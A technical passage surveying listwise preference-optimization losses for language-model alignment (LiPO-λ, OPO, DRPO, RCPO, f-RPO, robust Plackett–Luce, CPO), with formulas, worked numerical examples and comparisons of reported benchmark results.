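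The analogy with search is imperfect because a search engine shows its ranking to the user, whereas a language model writes one answer. The implicit reward also measures how much more probable training has made an answer, so the policy may still almost never write the answer it ranks first. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the language model to the retriever that finds candidate documents and the reward model to the reranker that sorts them, which describes best-of-n sampling well. Only experiments can show whether learning to rank a handful of sampled answers makes a policy write better ones.

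### The λ weight

Liu and colleagues object that pairwise losses ignore the rest of the list, and that nearly all existing losses, including ListMLE, use only the order of the labels. LiPO-λ addresses both points by multiplying each pair's logistic loss by a weight:

L_LiPO-λ = Σ Δ_ij log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))), over all pairs with ψ_i > ψ_j

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| × |1/D(τ(i)) − 1/D(τ(j))|

Here G_i = 2^ψ_i − 1 is the gain of answer i, τ(i) is its rank when the answers are sorted by the policy's current scores, and D(τ) = log(1 + τ) is the rank discount. The weight comes from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality:

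DCG = Σ G_i / D(τ(i))

DCG is highest when the best answers are at the top. Swapping only answers i and j changes DCG by Δ_ij.

The gain accounts for the size of the quality gap. Its exponential has a large effect on integer grades from 0 to 4, a common scale in search, where the top grade has a gain of 15 and the next a gain of 7. The effect is much smaller for labels between 0 and 1, because the gain then also runs from 0 to 1 and never differs from the label by more than 0.09.

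The discount makes the top of the list count most. With logarithms to base 2, 1/D is 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43 for the first four ranks. Swapping the first two answers therefore changes this factor by 0.37, and swapping the third and fourth changes it by only 0.07. (Another base would multiply every weight by the same constant.)

Because the ranks come from the policy's current scores, the weights change during training. A rise in one answer's score can also change the weights of pairs that don't include it, which is why Liu and colleagues call the method listwise even though its formula is a sum over pairs. They cite earlier research on search in which ranks from the model's own predictions gave smoother optimization than fixed ranks from the labels. At the first step, every implicit reward is zero, so the ranks depend on how the code breaks ties.

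Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with order-only losses by comparing two lists, one labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The first list has an excellent answer and a terrible one, while the three answers in the second are about equally good. Plackett–Luce training and DPO on all pairs treat the two lists identically. Under LiPO-λ, the gains of the first and last answers differ by 0.979 in the first list and 0.0196 in the second. If the policy ranks the answers in the same places in both lists, that pair gets about 50 times as much weight in the first list.

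The ranks can have less obvious effects. In the RRHF example, the four answers score −1.2, −0.9, −1.5 and −1.0, from best to worst. Suppose these scores are implicit rewards and the answers' labels are 1.00, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.00. The policy ranks the second-best answer first, the worst second, the best third and the third-best last.

| Pair | Policy's order | Gain difference | Discount difference | Weight |
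|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and second | Wrong | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Best and third | Right | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Best and worst | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Second and third | Right | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Second and worst | Right | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Third and worst | Wrong | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The two largest weights belong to pairs that are already in the right order. Both contain the second-best answer, which is ranked first and is far better than the answer paired with it. The two best answers are in the wrong order, but their pair has the smallest weight because they are nearly equal in quality. DPO on all pairs would push the best answer's score up by 1.55 and the second-best's by 0.25, whereas LiPO-λ pushes them up by 0.11 and 0.25. LiPO-λ gives little weight to the order of two good answers and much more to keeping a good answer above the bad ones.

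### Seven losses on the same lists

Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the same lists with each loss to make the comparison fair. They used T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, as the policy. After SFT, it wrote eight answers to each prompt. The prompts came from Reddit TL;DR, a summarization dataset, and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data.

An 11-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, then compared every pair of answers and estimated the probability that the first was better. An answer's label was its average probability of winning against the answers in its list. The labels therefore measure quality relative to the list, so an excellent answer among seven equally excellent ones would get about 0.5.

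The table shows how often, in percent, each trained policy's answer beat the one in the dataset. One judge was the reward model that labeled the training lists, and the other was PaLM 2, a larger Google language model that was not used in training.

| Loss | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, each answer alone | 49.43 | 39.94 | 57.55 | 21.97 |
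| Cross-entropy, each answer alone | 64.14 | 49.28 | 71.35 | 25.72 |
| Softmax over the list | 75.40 | 58.60 | 73.21 | 28.87 |
| SLiC | 87.23 | 67.16 | 89.68 | 42.07 |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| PL-DPO | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

The first two losses do worst, even though they use the label values most directly, by fitting each answer's implicit reward to its label. One likely reason is that the implicit reward differs from the true reward by β log Z(x), a term that cancels when a loss compares two answers but not when it fits each answer separately.

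PL-DPO, which uses the whole ranking at once, does no better than DPO on all pairs. LiPO-λ leads in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the judge. On TL;DR, it beats DPO by 2.1 points under the reward model and by 1.2 under PaLM 2. The 95% confidence intervals for the PaLM 2 results are about ±1.1 points and overlap. On dialogue, the lead under PaLM 2 is clearer, at 3.1 points.

The reward-model columns are less trustworthy because the same reward model labeled the lists, selected the best checkpoint of each training run and judged the results. It also agreed with human preferences on only 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs. On dialogue, LiPO-λ had a win rate of 93% under the reward model but 48% under PaLM 2.

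Liu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose among the answers of three policies. Three people judged each case, and the majority decided.

| Policy and task | LiPO-λ | DPO on all pairs | PL-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, TL;DR | 40% | 19% | 16% |
| T5-large, dialogue | 27% | 20% | 20% |
| 11-billion-parameter T5, TL;DR | 27% | 25% | 19% |

The first row is the strongest result for LiPO-λ, although the methods differ less in average quality ratings than in how often their responses were chosen. The ratings were 3.80 out of 5 for LiPO-λ, 3.63 for DPO and 3.67 for PL-DPO. With the larger policy, the lead over DPO shrinks to two percentage points. The differences between the larger policies were also small when PaLM 2 was the judge, with LiPO-λ ahead of DPO by 1.4 points on TL;DR and 1.0 on dialogue.

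Longer lists helped most of the losses on TL;DR, but only LiPO-λ improved consistently as the lists grew to eight answers. Liu and colleagues also tested the two factors of the weight by holding either the gain difference or the discount difference constant. The complete weight worked best on both datasets.

A final experiment used no reward model, only human rankings from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which volunteers ranked the replies. LiPO-λ had a win rate of 27.1% as judged by PaLM 2, compared with 25.5% for DPO and 23.5% for PL-DPO. With only 155 test prompts, the lead over DPO is about two and a half prompts. The experiment also can't show any benefit from using the size of quality gaps, because a ranking of three replies always produces the labels 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, whether the replies are nearly equal or far apart in quality.

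All these experiments used T5, a model family from 2019, and trained on fixed sets of answers. The SFT model generated these answers beforehand, except in the OpenAssistant test. Liu and colleagues name the lack of on-policy training as a limitation. Labeling also takes many comparisons, because their number grows with the square of the list length.

### Tests by other researchers

Two groups proposing rival losses have used LiPO-λ as a baseline, so they had no incentive to overstate its performance. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, trained small Qwen1.5 models on lists of eight answers to prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's preferred replies. At 1.8 billion parameters, LiPO-λ won 63.0% of comparisons, DPO on all pairs 56.2% and PL-DPO 55.1%. At 0.5 billion, all three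 won between 34% and 36%, and the differences were within the margin of error.

Zhou and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four AI-scored answers per prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, LiPO-λ reached a length-controlled win rate of 25.3%, against 15.1% for ordinary DPO. The comparison doesn't include DPO on all pairs, so we can't separate how much of the 10-point lead comes from the weights and how much from training on more than two answers.

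Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, make it possible to separate the two. They trained Mistral-7B on lists of eight responses and compared each policy with the SFT model, using two reward models and two benchmarks judged by GPT-4. The figures are win rates in percent.

| Loss | Preference model | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst only | 71.90 | 70.66 | 74.75 | 52.19 | 67.38 |
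| DPO on all pairs | 85.34 | 83.31 | 82.79 | 61.56 | 78.25 |
| PL-DPO | 83.79 | 83.61 | 83.46 | 66.56 | 79.35 |
| LiPO-λ | 85.11 | 82.52 | 86.13 | 69.06 | 80.71 |

In these tests, training on all the pairs in the list mattered much more than how the loss weighted them. Going from one pair per prompt to all pairs added 11 points to the average, and the λ weights added another 2.5. About three quarters of that smaller gain came from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. Both reward models scored DPO on all pairs slightly higher than LiPO-λ. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, DPO again scored higher with the reward models, while LiPO-λ scored higher on the benchmarks.

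An experiment in image generation gives a rough indication of which factor in the weight matters more. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula but took the ranks from the labels instead of the model's scores. On a test of how closely images follow their prompts, DPO raised the starting model's score from 74.65 to 78.84. Adding the gain factor increased the score to 79.15, and adding the discount as well increased it to 79.26. Most of the small improvement over DPO therefore came from the gain factor, which weights pairs by the gap in quality.

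The weight itself may not be the best choice either. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, explain that it optimizes only a loose bound on normalized DCG, and they mainly use another weight with a tighter bound. Its discount factor depends on how far apart two answers are in the ranking rather than how near they are to the top. Neighbors get a factor of 0.37 anywhere in the list, and answers two places apart get 0.13. The method ranks good and bad answers in English and a second language, with labels set by hand. With Llama-3-8B, it beat a DPO baseline in all five languages tested, and they report gains with several weighting schemes. But the method also added an SFT term and compared answers across languages, so the comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the weight.

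Some results published under similar names don't test LiPO-λ. *EPO* (2025), on generating protein structures, uses "LiPO" to mean the Plackett–Luce loss, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) describes LiPO the same way. The "LambdaRank" loss of Jin and colleagues has no λ weight, which makes it DPO applied to all pairs.

*LamPO* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses reward gaps, but in on-policy training. It modifies GRPO, which compares each sampled answer's reward with the average of its group. LamPO instead averages the reward gaps between an answer and each of the others, multiplying each gap by a factor that is larger when the policy already assigns the answer a higher probability than the other. It has no rank discount. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 53.6% with LamPO and 51.4% with GRPO. Part of that difference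 comes from an extra reward for word overlap with a reference solution. Without that reward, LamPO scored 89.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark, level with GRPO's 89.3%, but still led by about 3 points on the 2024 AIME, a contest with 30 problems.

These tasks have answers that a program can check. Yuan and colleagues warn that using gaps may amplify the errors of a noisy reward model. The same concern applies to LiPO-λ, since a large gap between two labels gives a pair more weight even when the reward model orders them wrongly.

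## Later listwise losses: ranking metrics, choice models, divergences and noisy rankings

LiPO-λ uses DCG, the measure of search quality, only to weight its pairwise losses. Two methods from 2024 train directly on a smoothed version of the ranking score instead of on pairs. Zhao and colleagues first called their method Ordinal Preference Optimization (OPO), then renamed it Permutative Preference Alignment in a revised paper, *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025). Zhou and colleagues proposed Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO) in a paper now titled *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment*.

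### NDCG and how to differentiate a sort

The highest DCG a list can reach depends on its labels, so DCG values from different prompts are hard to compare. Normalized DCG (NDCG) divides by that maximum, which gives every perfect ranking a score of 1:

NDCG = (1 / DCG_max) × Σ (2^ψ_i − 1) / log₂(1 + τ(i))

As before, ψ_i is the quality label and τ(i) is the answer's rank under the policy's scores. In the earlier LiPO-λ example, the labels are 1.00, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.00 and the scores are −1.2, −0.9, −1.5 and −1.0. The policy therefore ranks the second-best answer first, the worst second and the best third. DCG is 1.61 and its maximum is 1.80, so NDCG is 0.90. NDCG is high despite the poor order because an almost perfect answer is in first place, which has the most weight. Even the reverse of the correct order would have an NDCG of 0.65.

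Gradient training can't use NDCG directly. Raising the best answer's score from −1.2 to −1.01 leaves NDCG unchanged because the order stays the same. When the score passes −1.0, the best answer overtakes the worst and NDCG jumps to 0.97. The derivative is zero everywhere except at such jumps, where it is undefined.

OPO smooths out the jumps with NeuralSort, a 2019 technique that fills each place in the ranking with a weighted mix of all the answers. For place d in a list of K, the weight of answer i is proportional to

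exp([(K + 1 − 2d) s_i − Σ_j |s_i − s_j|] / T)

The factor in front of s_i is positive for first place, which gives high scores the most weight, and negative for last place, which gives low scores the most. The sum of distances matters most in the middle of the list, where it favors answers whose scores are close to the others. A higher temperature T spreads the weight for each place more evenly across the answers. With T = 1, the weight for first place in the example is 40% on the second-best answer, 36% on the worst, 20% on the best and 4% on the third-best. With T = 0.1, it is 73% on the second-best and 27% on the worst.

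The weights for each place add up to one, but the weights of one answer across all the places may not, so some answers could count more than once. OPO corrects this by rescaling the table of weights until both rows and columns add up to one. Its loss is then

L_OPO = −(1 / DCG_max) × Σ_d Ĝ_d / log₂(1 + d)

where Ĝ_d is the weighted average of the gains 2^ψ_i − 1 at place d. A small change in any score now causes a small change in the loss.

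DRPO gets the same effect from a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons between neighbors that swaps any two in the wrong order. DRPO makes each swap partial. With a steepness of 1, the network completes 79% of the swap if the lower neighbor outscores the upper one by 0.3, and half if their scores are equal. A partial swap only moves weight between two answers, so rows and columns add up to one without rescaling.

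### What the smoothed scores gain

On Mistral-7B, OPO averaged 80.85% over the four tests tabulated in the previous section, against 80.71% for LiPO-λ. A variant of DPO that compared only the best answer with each of the other seven reached 79.23%, slightly more than DPO on all 28 pairs. The revised paper reports a clearer lead for OPO with Llama-3.1-8B. OPO won 74.3% of comparisons with the starting model under one reward model and 61.3% on AlpacaEval, against 73.0% and 60.4% for the best rival on each.

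Zhao and colleagues also paid 20 people to compare 300 pairs of answers. The raters preferred OPO to DPO in 55% of cases and to LiPO-λ in 54%. Since the 300 pairs covered three match-ups, each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, too few to distinguish 55% from an even split.

Ablations by Zhao and colleagues make it doubtful that NDCG itself produces the gains. Lowering the temperature brings the smoothed score closer to true NDCG, yet it made the trained models worse. They explain that a close approximation reproduces NDCG's flat stretches, where the gradient vanishes, and its sudden steps, where the gradient spikes. They settled on T = 1, which in the example above barely separates the best-scored answer from the next. Replacing the exponential gain with the plain label made little difference, but leaving out the rescaling cut the win rate of a Qwen2-0.5B model from 64% to 57%.

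DRPO changes the score as well as the loss. It drops the reference model and starts from the average log-probability per token, as RRHF and PRO do. It then adds a fixed bonus for each place an answer is below the top of the labeled ranking, so a better answer must lead by a margin that grows with the distance in rank. It also subtracts a fraction of the recent average score of answers at the same rank.

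This new score accounts for much of DRPO's advantage. With Qwen1.5-0.5B, DRPO won 42.8% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred replies, as judged by GPT-4, and LiPO-λ won 35.6%. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the new score with DPO's implicit reward, DRPO's win rate fell to 38.3%. That left it 2.7 points ahead of LiPO-λ, less than the reported spread of either result. With the 1.8-billion-parameter model, adding the new score to PiRank, another loss built on differentiable sorting, raised its win rate from 50.7% to 66.6%, close to DRPO's 69.1%. On Mistral-7B, DRPO scored 26.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.3% for LiPO-λ, but scored slightly lower than LiPO-λ on MT-Bench.

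Zhou and colleagues justify choosing NDCG by showing that it rose with the win rate during DRPO training. This is weak support, because almost any measure of quality improves over a successful training run.

### Ranked choice models

Another line of work keeps maximum likelihood but replaces the model of how people rank. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses choice models from economics and marketing, which predict which of the available products a customer will pick. In its framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), the prompt is the context, the K answers are the options, and the data contain either the best answer or the top few in order. Any choice model that turns rewards into probabilities can supply the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the recorded choices, with DPO's implicit reward used as the reward.

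With the multinomial logit, the standard choice model in economics, this gives the Plackett–Luce loss of PL-DPO, cut off after the top few places. The second model that Tang and Feng tried is the Mallows model, from 1957. It assumes a single correct ranking and makes any other ranking less likely the further it is from the correct one:

P(ranking) ∝ φ^d, with φ between 0 and 1

Here d is a ranking's distance from the correct ranking, which in the simplest version is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. The dispersion φ describes how much people disagree about a prompt. When φ is near zero, almost everyone gives the correct ranking, and when it is near one, all rankings are about equally likely. With three answers and φ = 0.5, people give the correct ranking 38% of the time and its reverse 5% of the time.

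For most distances, the probability of a particular choice is a sum over all possible rankings, which is impractical for training. Tang and Feng use a less common distance, the reverse major index, because it gives a simple result. The probability that someone picks answer i from a list of K is

P(i) = φ^(d_i) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(K−1))

where d_i is the number of answers in the list that are better than i. With four answers and φ = 0.5, the probabilities are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7% from best to worst.

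Plackett–Luce probabilities depend on how far apart the rewards are, but under the Mallows model the better of two answers wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), or 67% in this example, whatever the gap. RCPO's Mallows version is designed to ignore the size of quality gaps, which LiPO-λ is meant to use. Tang and Feng suggest that ignoring gap size makes the Mallows version less sensitive to noisy feedback.

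The exact Mallows loss counts the answers that the policy scores above the chosen one. A count has no useful gradient, so they replace each yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid:

L_Mallows = −log φ(x) × Σ σ(s_i − s_best), over all other answers i

For each prompt, φ(x) is estimated from a measure of entropy, and prompts with less disagreement get more weight. When training uses the top two of five answers, the sum becomes 4σ(s_2 − s_1) plus σ(s_j − s_2) for each of the other three.

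Because of its sigmoid, the Mallows loss gives little weight to the policy's largest mistakes. If the policy scores the worse of two answers higher by 4, DPO's loss gives that pair a weight of 0.98, close to its maximum. The Mallows loss gives it 0.02, because a sigmoid is almost flat that far from zero, and gives the most weight to pairs with nearly equal scores. This protects the policy from badly wrong labels, but it also leaves the policy's worst errors almost uncorrected.

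Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers to UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to rank the answers. The table gives win rates in percent against answers from GPT-4 models, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical prompts.

| Loss | Data used | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pair | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
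| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Plackett–Luce | Top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows | One pair | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows | Top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |
| Mallows | Full ranking of five | 51.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 |

With pairs alone, switching from DPO to the Mallows loss added 8.5 points to the raw AlpacaEval win rate, and going from pairs to the top two of five added another 4.3. The best Mallows model leads DPO by only 0.7 points on the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' tendency to favor long answers, so much of the raw gain probably reflects longer answers. On Arena-Hard, which has no such correction here, the lead is 4.6 points.

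DPO on all pairs did worse than DPO on one pair, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. Recording more of the ranking didn't clearly help either. The raw rates were 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1% when the top one, two, three and four of five answers were recorded, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng think the order of the weaker answers may be harder to judge and so add noise.

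They also describe the top-two Mallows method as consistently better on two other models, but their results are mixed. With Gemma-2-9B, DPO beats it on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 58.0% to 55.6%. With Mistral-7B, SimPO, a pairwise method without a reference model, beats it on Arena-Hard, 19.3% to 16.9%.

### f-RPO: separating good ranks from bad ones

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, October 2026) introduces f-RPO, which drops the probability model of rankings. f-RPO treats each ranked list as samples from two distributions, an "aligned" one made mostly of high-ranked answers and an "unaligned" one made mostly of low-ranked answers. It then trains the model so that its implicit reward distinguishes the two as well as possible.

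For a list of K answers, the method first samples a rank i with probability ρ(i), proportional to K − i, and counts the answer at that rank as aligned. It then samples a lower rank j with probability q(j | i), proportional to j − i, and counts that answer as unaligned. In a list of five, the best answer supplies 40% of the aligned samples and none of the unaligned ones. The third supplies 20% of the aligned samples and 13% of the unaligned ones, and the worst supplies 0% and 54%.

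An f-divergence is a measure of how different two distributions are, and each choice of measure gives a different loss. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, gives

L_TV = ½ Σ_i ρ(i) [−σ(s_i) + Σ_(j>i) q(j | i) σ(s_j)], for i = 1 to K−1

where s_i is DPO's implicit reward. In practice the loss is an average over prompts, with every rank included at its proper weight, so nothing needs to be drawn at random. Collecting the terms for five answers shows what it does:

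L_TV = ½ [−0.40σ(s_1) − 0.26σ(s_2) − 0.07σ(s_3) + 0.19σ(s_4) + 0.54σ(s_5)]

Training raises the scores of the three best answers and lowers those of the two worst, pushing hardest on the answers at the ends of the list. Unlike the Plackett–Luce loss, this loss never compares two scores, and the other answers affect how an answer is trained only by determining its rank.

Haldar and colleagues prove that at the exact optimum a better answer never has a lower implicit reward than a worse one, though the two can tie. The optimum for total variation has only two levels of reward, one for answers to raise and one for answers to lower, so any finer order has to come from stopping training before the optimum. Their other main variant uses the reverse KL divergence and replaces the two sigmoid terms with e^(−s_i) and s_j. On a fixed dataset this loss has no minimum, because lowering the worst answer's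 probability always reduces the loss further.

For the experiments, five model configurations of different strengths answered each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model ranked the answers. Haldar and colleagues kept only lists in which neighboring answers differed by at least 0.5 in reward, which left 1,675 prompts for training and 369 for testing. These lists are easier to rank than most, because the weakest configuration's answer came last 80% of the time even before filtering, and the filter removed lists containing answers with similar rewards.

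They trained base Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which had learned only to predict text. The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval prompts for which GPT-4.1-mini preferred the trained model's answer to its base model's.

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-DPO | 56.50 | 51.30 | 68.91 | 48.57 |
| RCPO with Mallows | 58.80 | 61.73 | 83.16 | 50.80 |
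| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.10 | 69.13 | 88.26 | 51.18 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.24 | 65.84 | 94.84 | 55.27 |

The f-RPO variants lead for every model, often by a wide margin. The margin is much smaller for Llama 8B, where the judge slightly preferred the untrained model to the one trained with PL-DPO. A base model without instruction tuning is also easy to beat. Every loss used the same learning rate and β for a single pass over the data, about 105 updates. A loss that moves the policy faster has an advantage in such a short run, so tuning each method separately might narrow the gaps.

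Haldar and colleagues also compared ranked with pairwise training directly. Each list of five answers contains ten pairs, so they gave DPO 160 pairs per update and the ranked methods 16 lists, and ran both for the same number of updates. They then ranked the five answers to each test prompt by the policy's average log-probability per token. They compared this ranking with the reward model's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

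| Loss | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0314 | −0.0431 | 0.4390 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.0996 | 0.0420 | 0.4480 |
| PL-DPO | 0.1131 | 0.0471 | 0.4530 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.1492 | 0.1288 | 0.4858 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.1648 | 0.1538 | 0.4827 |

PL-DPO, which uses the ranking as a whole, beat pairwise DPO at every size, but by at most 0.014. Changing the loss to f-RPO made a larger difference. The two small models' correlations were all very low. Even the best 0.5-billion-parameter policy ordered only 56.7% of pairs correctly (chance is 50%) and gave its highest score to the best of the five answers 29% of the time (chance is 20%). The untrained 7-billion-parameter model ranked answers far better than any of the trained small ones, and training added less than 0.05 to its correlation.

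The figures may be low partly because the test ranks answers by their probability, while these losses train the change in probability relative to the reference model. A policy can move every answer's probability in the right direction and still give the best answer a low probability.

### Robust Plackett–Luce: when the ranking is wrong

All these methods treat the recorded ranking as correct, but annotators disagree and reward models make mistakes. An error in a ranking can affect every answer in the list. At the start of PL-DPO training, when all scores are zero, the loss pushes the four answers in a list by +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, from first to last. If an error puts the worst answer first, its push goes from −1.08 to +0.75. The other three each slip one place, so the push on the second-best answer goes from +0.42 to −0.08 and training starts to lower its score. Swapping the two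 middle answers does much less harm, since they only exchange +0.42 and −0.08.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, guards against such errors by preparing for the worst ranking. It assumes that the recorded ranking is right with probability 1 − δ, and that otherwise the true ranking could be whichever one gives the highest loss:

L_robust = (1 − δ) L_PL(recorded ranking) + δ max L_PL(any ranking)

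A list of K answers has K! possible rankings, or 24 for four answers and 40,320 for eight. The worst ranking always orders the answers from lowest score to highest, so finding it doesn't require checking them all.

In the Plackett–Luce formula, the numerators are the same for every ranking, and only the sums in the denominators can differ. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking changes only the sum taken after the first of them is removed. That sum is larger, and the loss higher, if the lower-scoring neighbor is removed first. Repeating such swaps raises the loss until the scores are in ascending order. For the scores −1.2, −0.9, −1.5 and −1.0, the recorded ranking has a loss of 3.33 and the ascending order has 3.78, so with δ = 0.1 the robust loss is 3.38.

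The extra term grows as the policy's scores spread out, because a reversed ranking raises the loss more when the gaps between scores are large. It therefore counteracts the tendency of Plackett–Luce training to keep widening those gaps.

The offline tests used UltraFeedback's lists of four answers and corrupted only the training labels, either by swapping the two adjacent answers with the closest scores or by moving a lower-ranked answer to first place. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B then ranked clean test lists, measured by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

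| Training labels | DPO | PL-DPO | Robust, δ = 0.05 | Robust, δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong answer first in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong answer first in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With δ = 0.05, the robust loss beat ordinary PL-DPO under all four noise conditions, and again with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Most of these gains are below 0.02. The large ones appear only when every training list has the wrong answer in first place, which is far more noise than any usable dataset would contain. Choosing δ well matters as much as using the correction, because δ = 0.10 did worse than no correction in seven of the eight noisy tests across the two models.

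Plain PL-DPO also held up better under the worst corruption than DPO, which trained on only one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. When the first place in a list is wrong, the model can still learn from the correct order of the other three answers, which a pair doesn't have.

In the online tests, the policy wrote new answers during training and a fixed reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. Without the correction, Qwen3-8B had a win rate of 25.0% with lists of two and 23.8% with lists of four, so longer lists alone did not help. The correction with δ = 0.05 raised these rates to 27.7% and 28.9%. The smaller model showed the same pattern. With δ = 0.02, its win rate rose from 7.8% to 10.2% for lists of two and from 5.9% to 10.5% for lists of four. Most of the improvement over ordinary pairwise training came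 from the correction, and lists of four added about a point at most. The best δ differed between the two models, and for Qwen3-8B with lists of four, δ = 0.02 gave only 24.2%.

### Several rankings of the same list

A list can also have more than one valid ranking, for instance if the most helpful answer is not the most harmless. λ-weighted listwise DPO, a method from 2025, gives each objective its own target probabilities over the answers in a list. It averages these targets using weights λ, which add up to one and express how much each objective matters, and trains the policy's implicit rewards to match the average. This λ is unrelated to the one in LiPO-λ.

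## CPO and KTO: rejected answers and unpaired ratings

Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a method for machine translation, starts from a scored list of three translations and trains on only the best and the worst. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no lists or pairs. Both methods lower the probability of bad answers and raise the probability of good ones, so neither is negative-only.

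### Why imitating human translations limits a model

Developers often train a translation model by SFT on sentences paired with human translations, called references. The model learns to reproduce the references, including their mistakes, and SFT doesn't teach it to avoid translations that are almost right. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) therefore checked the quality of the references in FLORES-200, a widely used translation dataset, by comparing them with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter translation model built on Llama 2. Two neural networks, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored each translation without using a reference.

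For translations into English, KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's version above the reference in 73% of cases and GPT-4's in 79%. For translations from English, those figures were 42% and 49%, and the references had the higher average score. The results from English are better evidence about human translators, because FLORES-200 consists of English sentences that people translated into other languages. For translations into English, the "reference" is therefore the original sentence, and a low score for it may reflect an error in the human translation that the models were given to translate.

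### Three candidates, two kept

To build the training data, Xu and colleagues scored the reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's translation of each sentence with the two metrics and averaged each translation's scores. They used the highest-scoring translation as the preferred one, y_w, and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, y_l, and discarded the third. This gave about 20,000 pairs, covering translation in both directions between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. They also added about 2,000 pairs that people had judged, but these made little difference.

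The rejected translations are mostly good, and their quality matters. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of the preferred translations that had words randomly deleted and swapped, the trained model scored 83.13 instead of 85.74 on KIWI-XXL for translation from English. ALMA scored 82.66 before this training, so most of the gain disappeared. A model that already translates well presumably learns little from rejecting scrambled sentences it would never write.

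### The CPO loss

If DPO's reference model were uniform, giving every translation the same probability, its two terms in the loss would cancel. This leaves

L_prefer = −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w | x) − β log π_θ(y_l | x))

Only the policy has to be in memory. Xu and colleagues support the step with a proof that, up to a constant, this loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss with an ideal policy as the reference model. The proof assumes that the ideal policy gives the preferred translation a probability of 1, and therefore every other translation a probability of 0. This makes the constant infinite, so the proof works better as motivation for the step than as a guarantee.

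CPO then adds an imitation term, the same SFT loss on the best answer that RRHF and PRO use:

L_CPO = L_prefer − log π_θ(y_w | x)

The imitation term comes from requiring the policy to stay close to the distribution of preferred translations. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the log-probabilities are −40 for the preferred translation and −38 for the rejected one. The first term pushes the preferred log-probability up and the rejected one down, each with a strength of 0.055. The imitation term, as printed in the paper, pushes the preferred one up with a strength of 1. If the code averages that term over the tokens of a 20-token translation, its strength falls to 0.05, about the same as the first term's. In both cases, CPO pushes the preferred translation up harder than it pushes the rejected one down.

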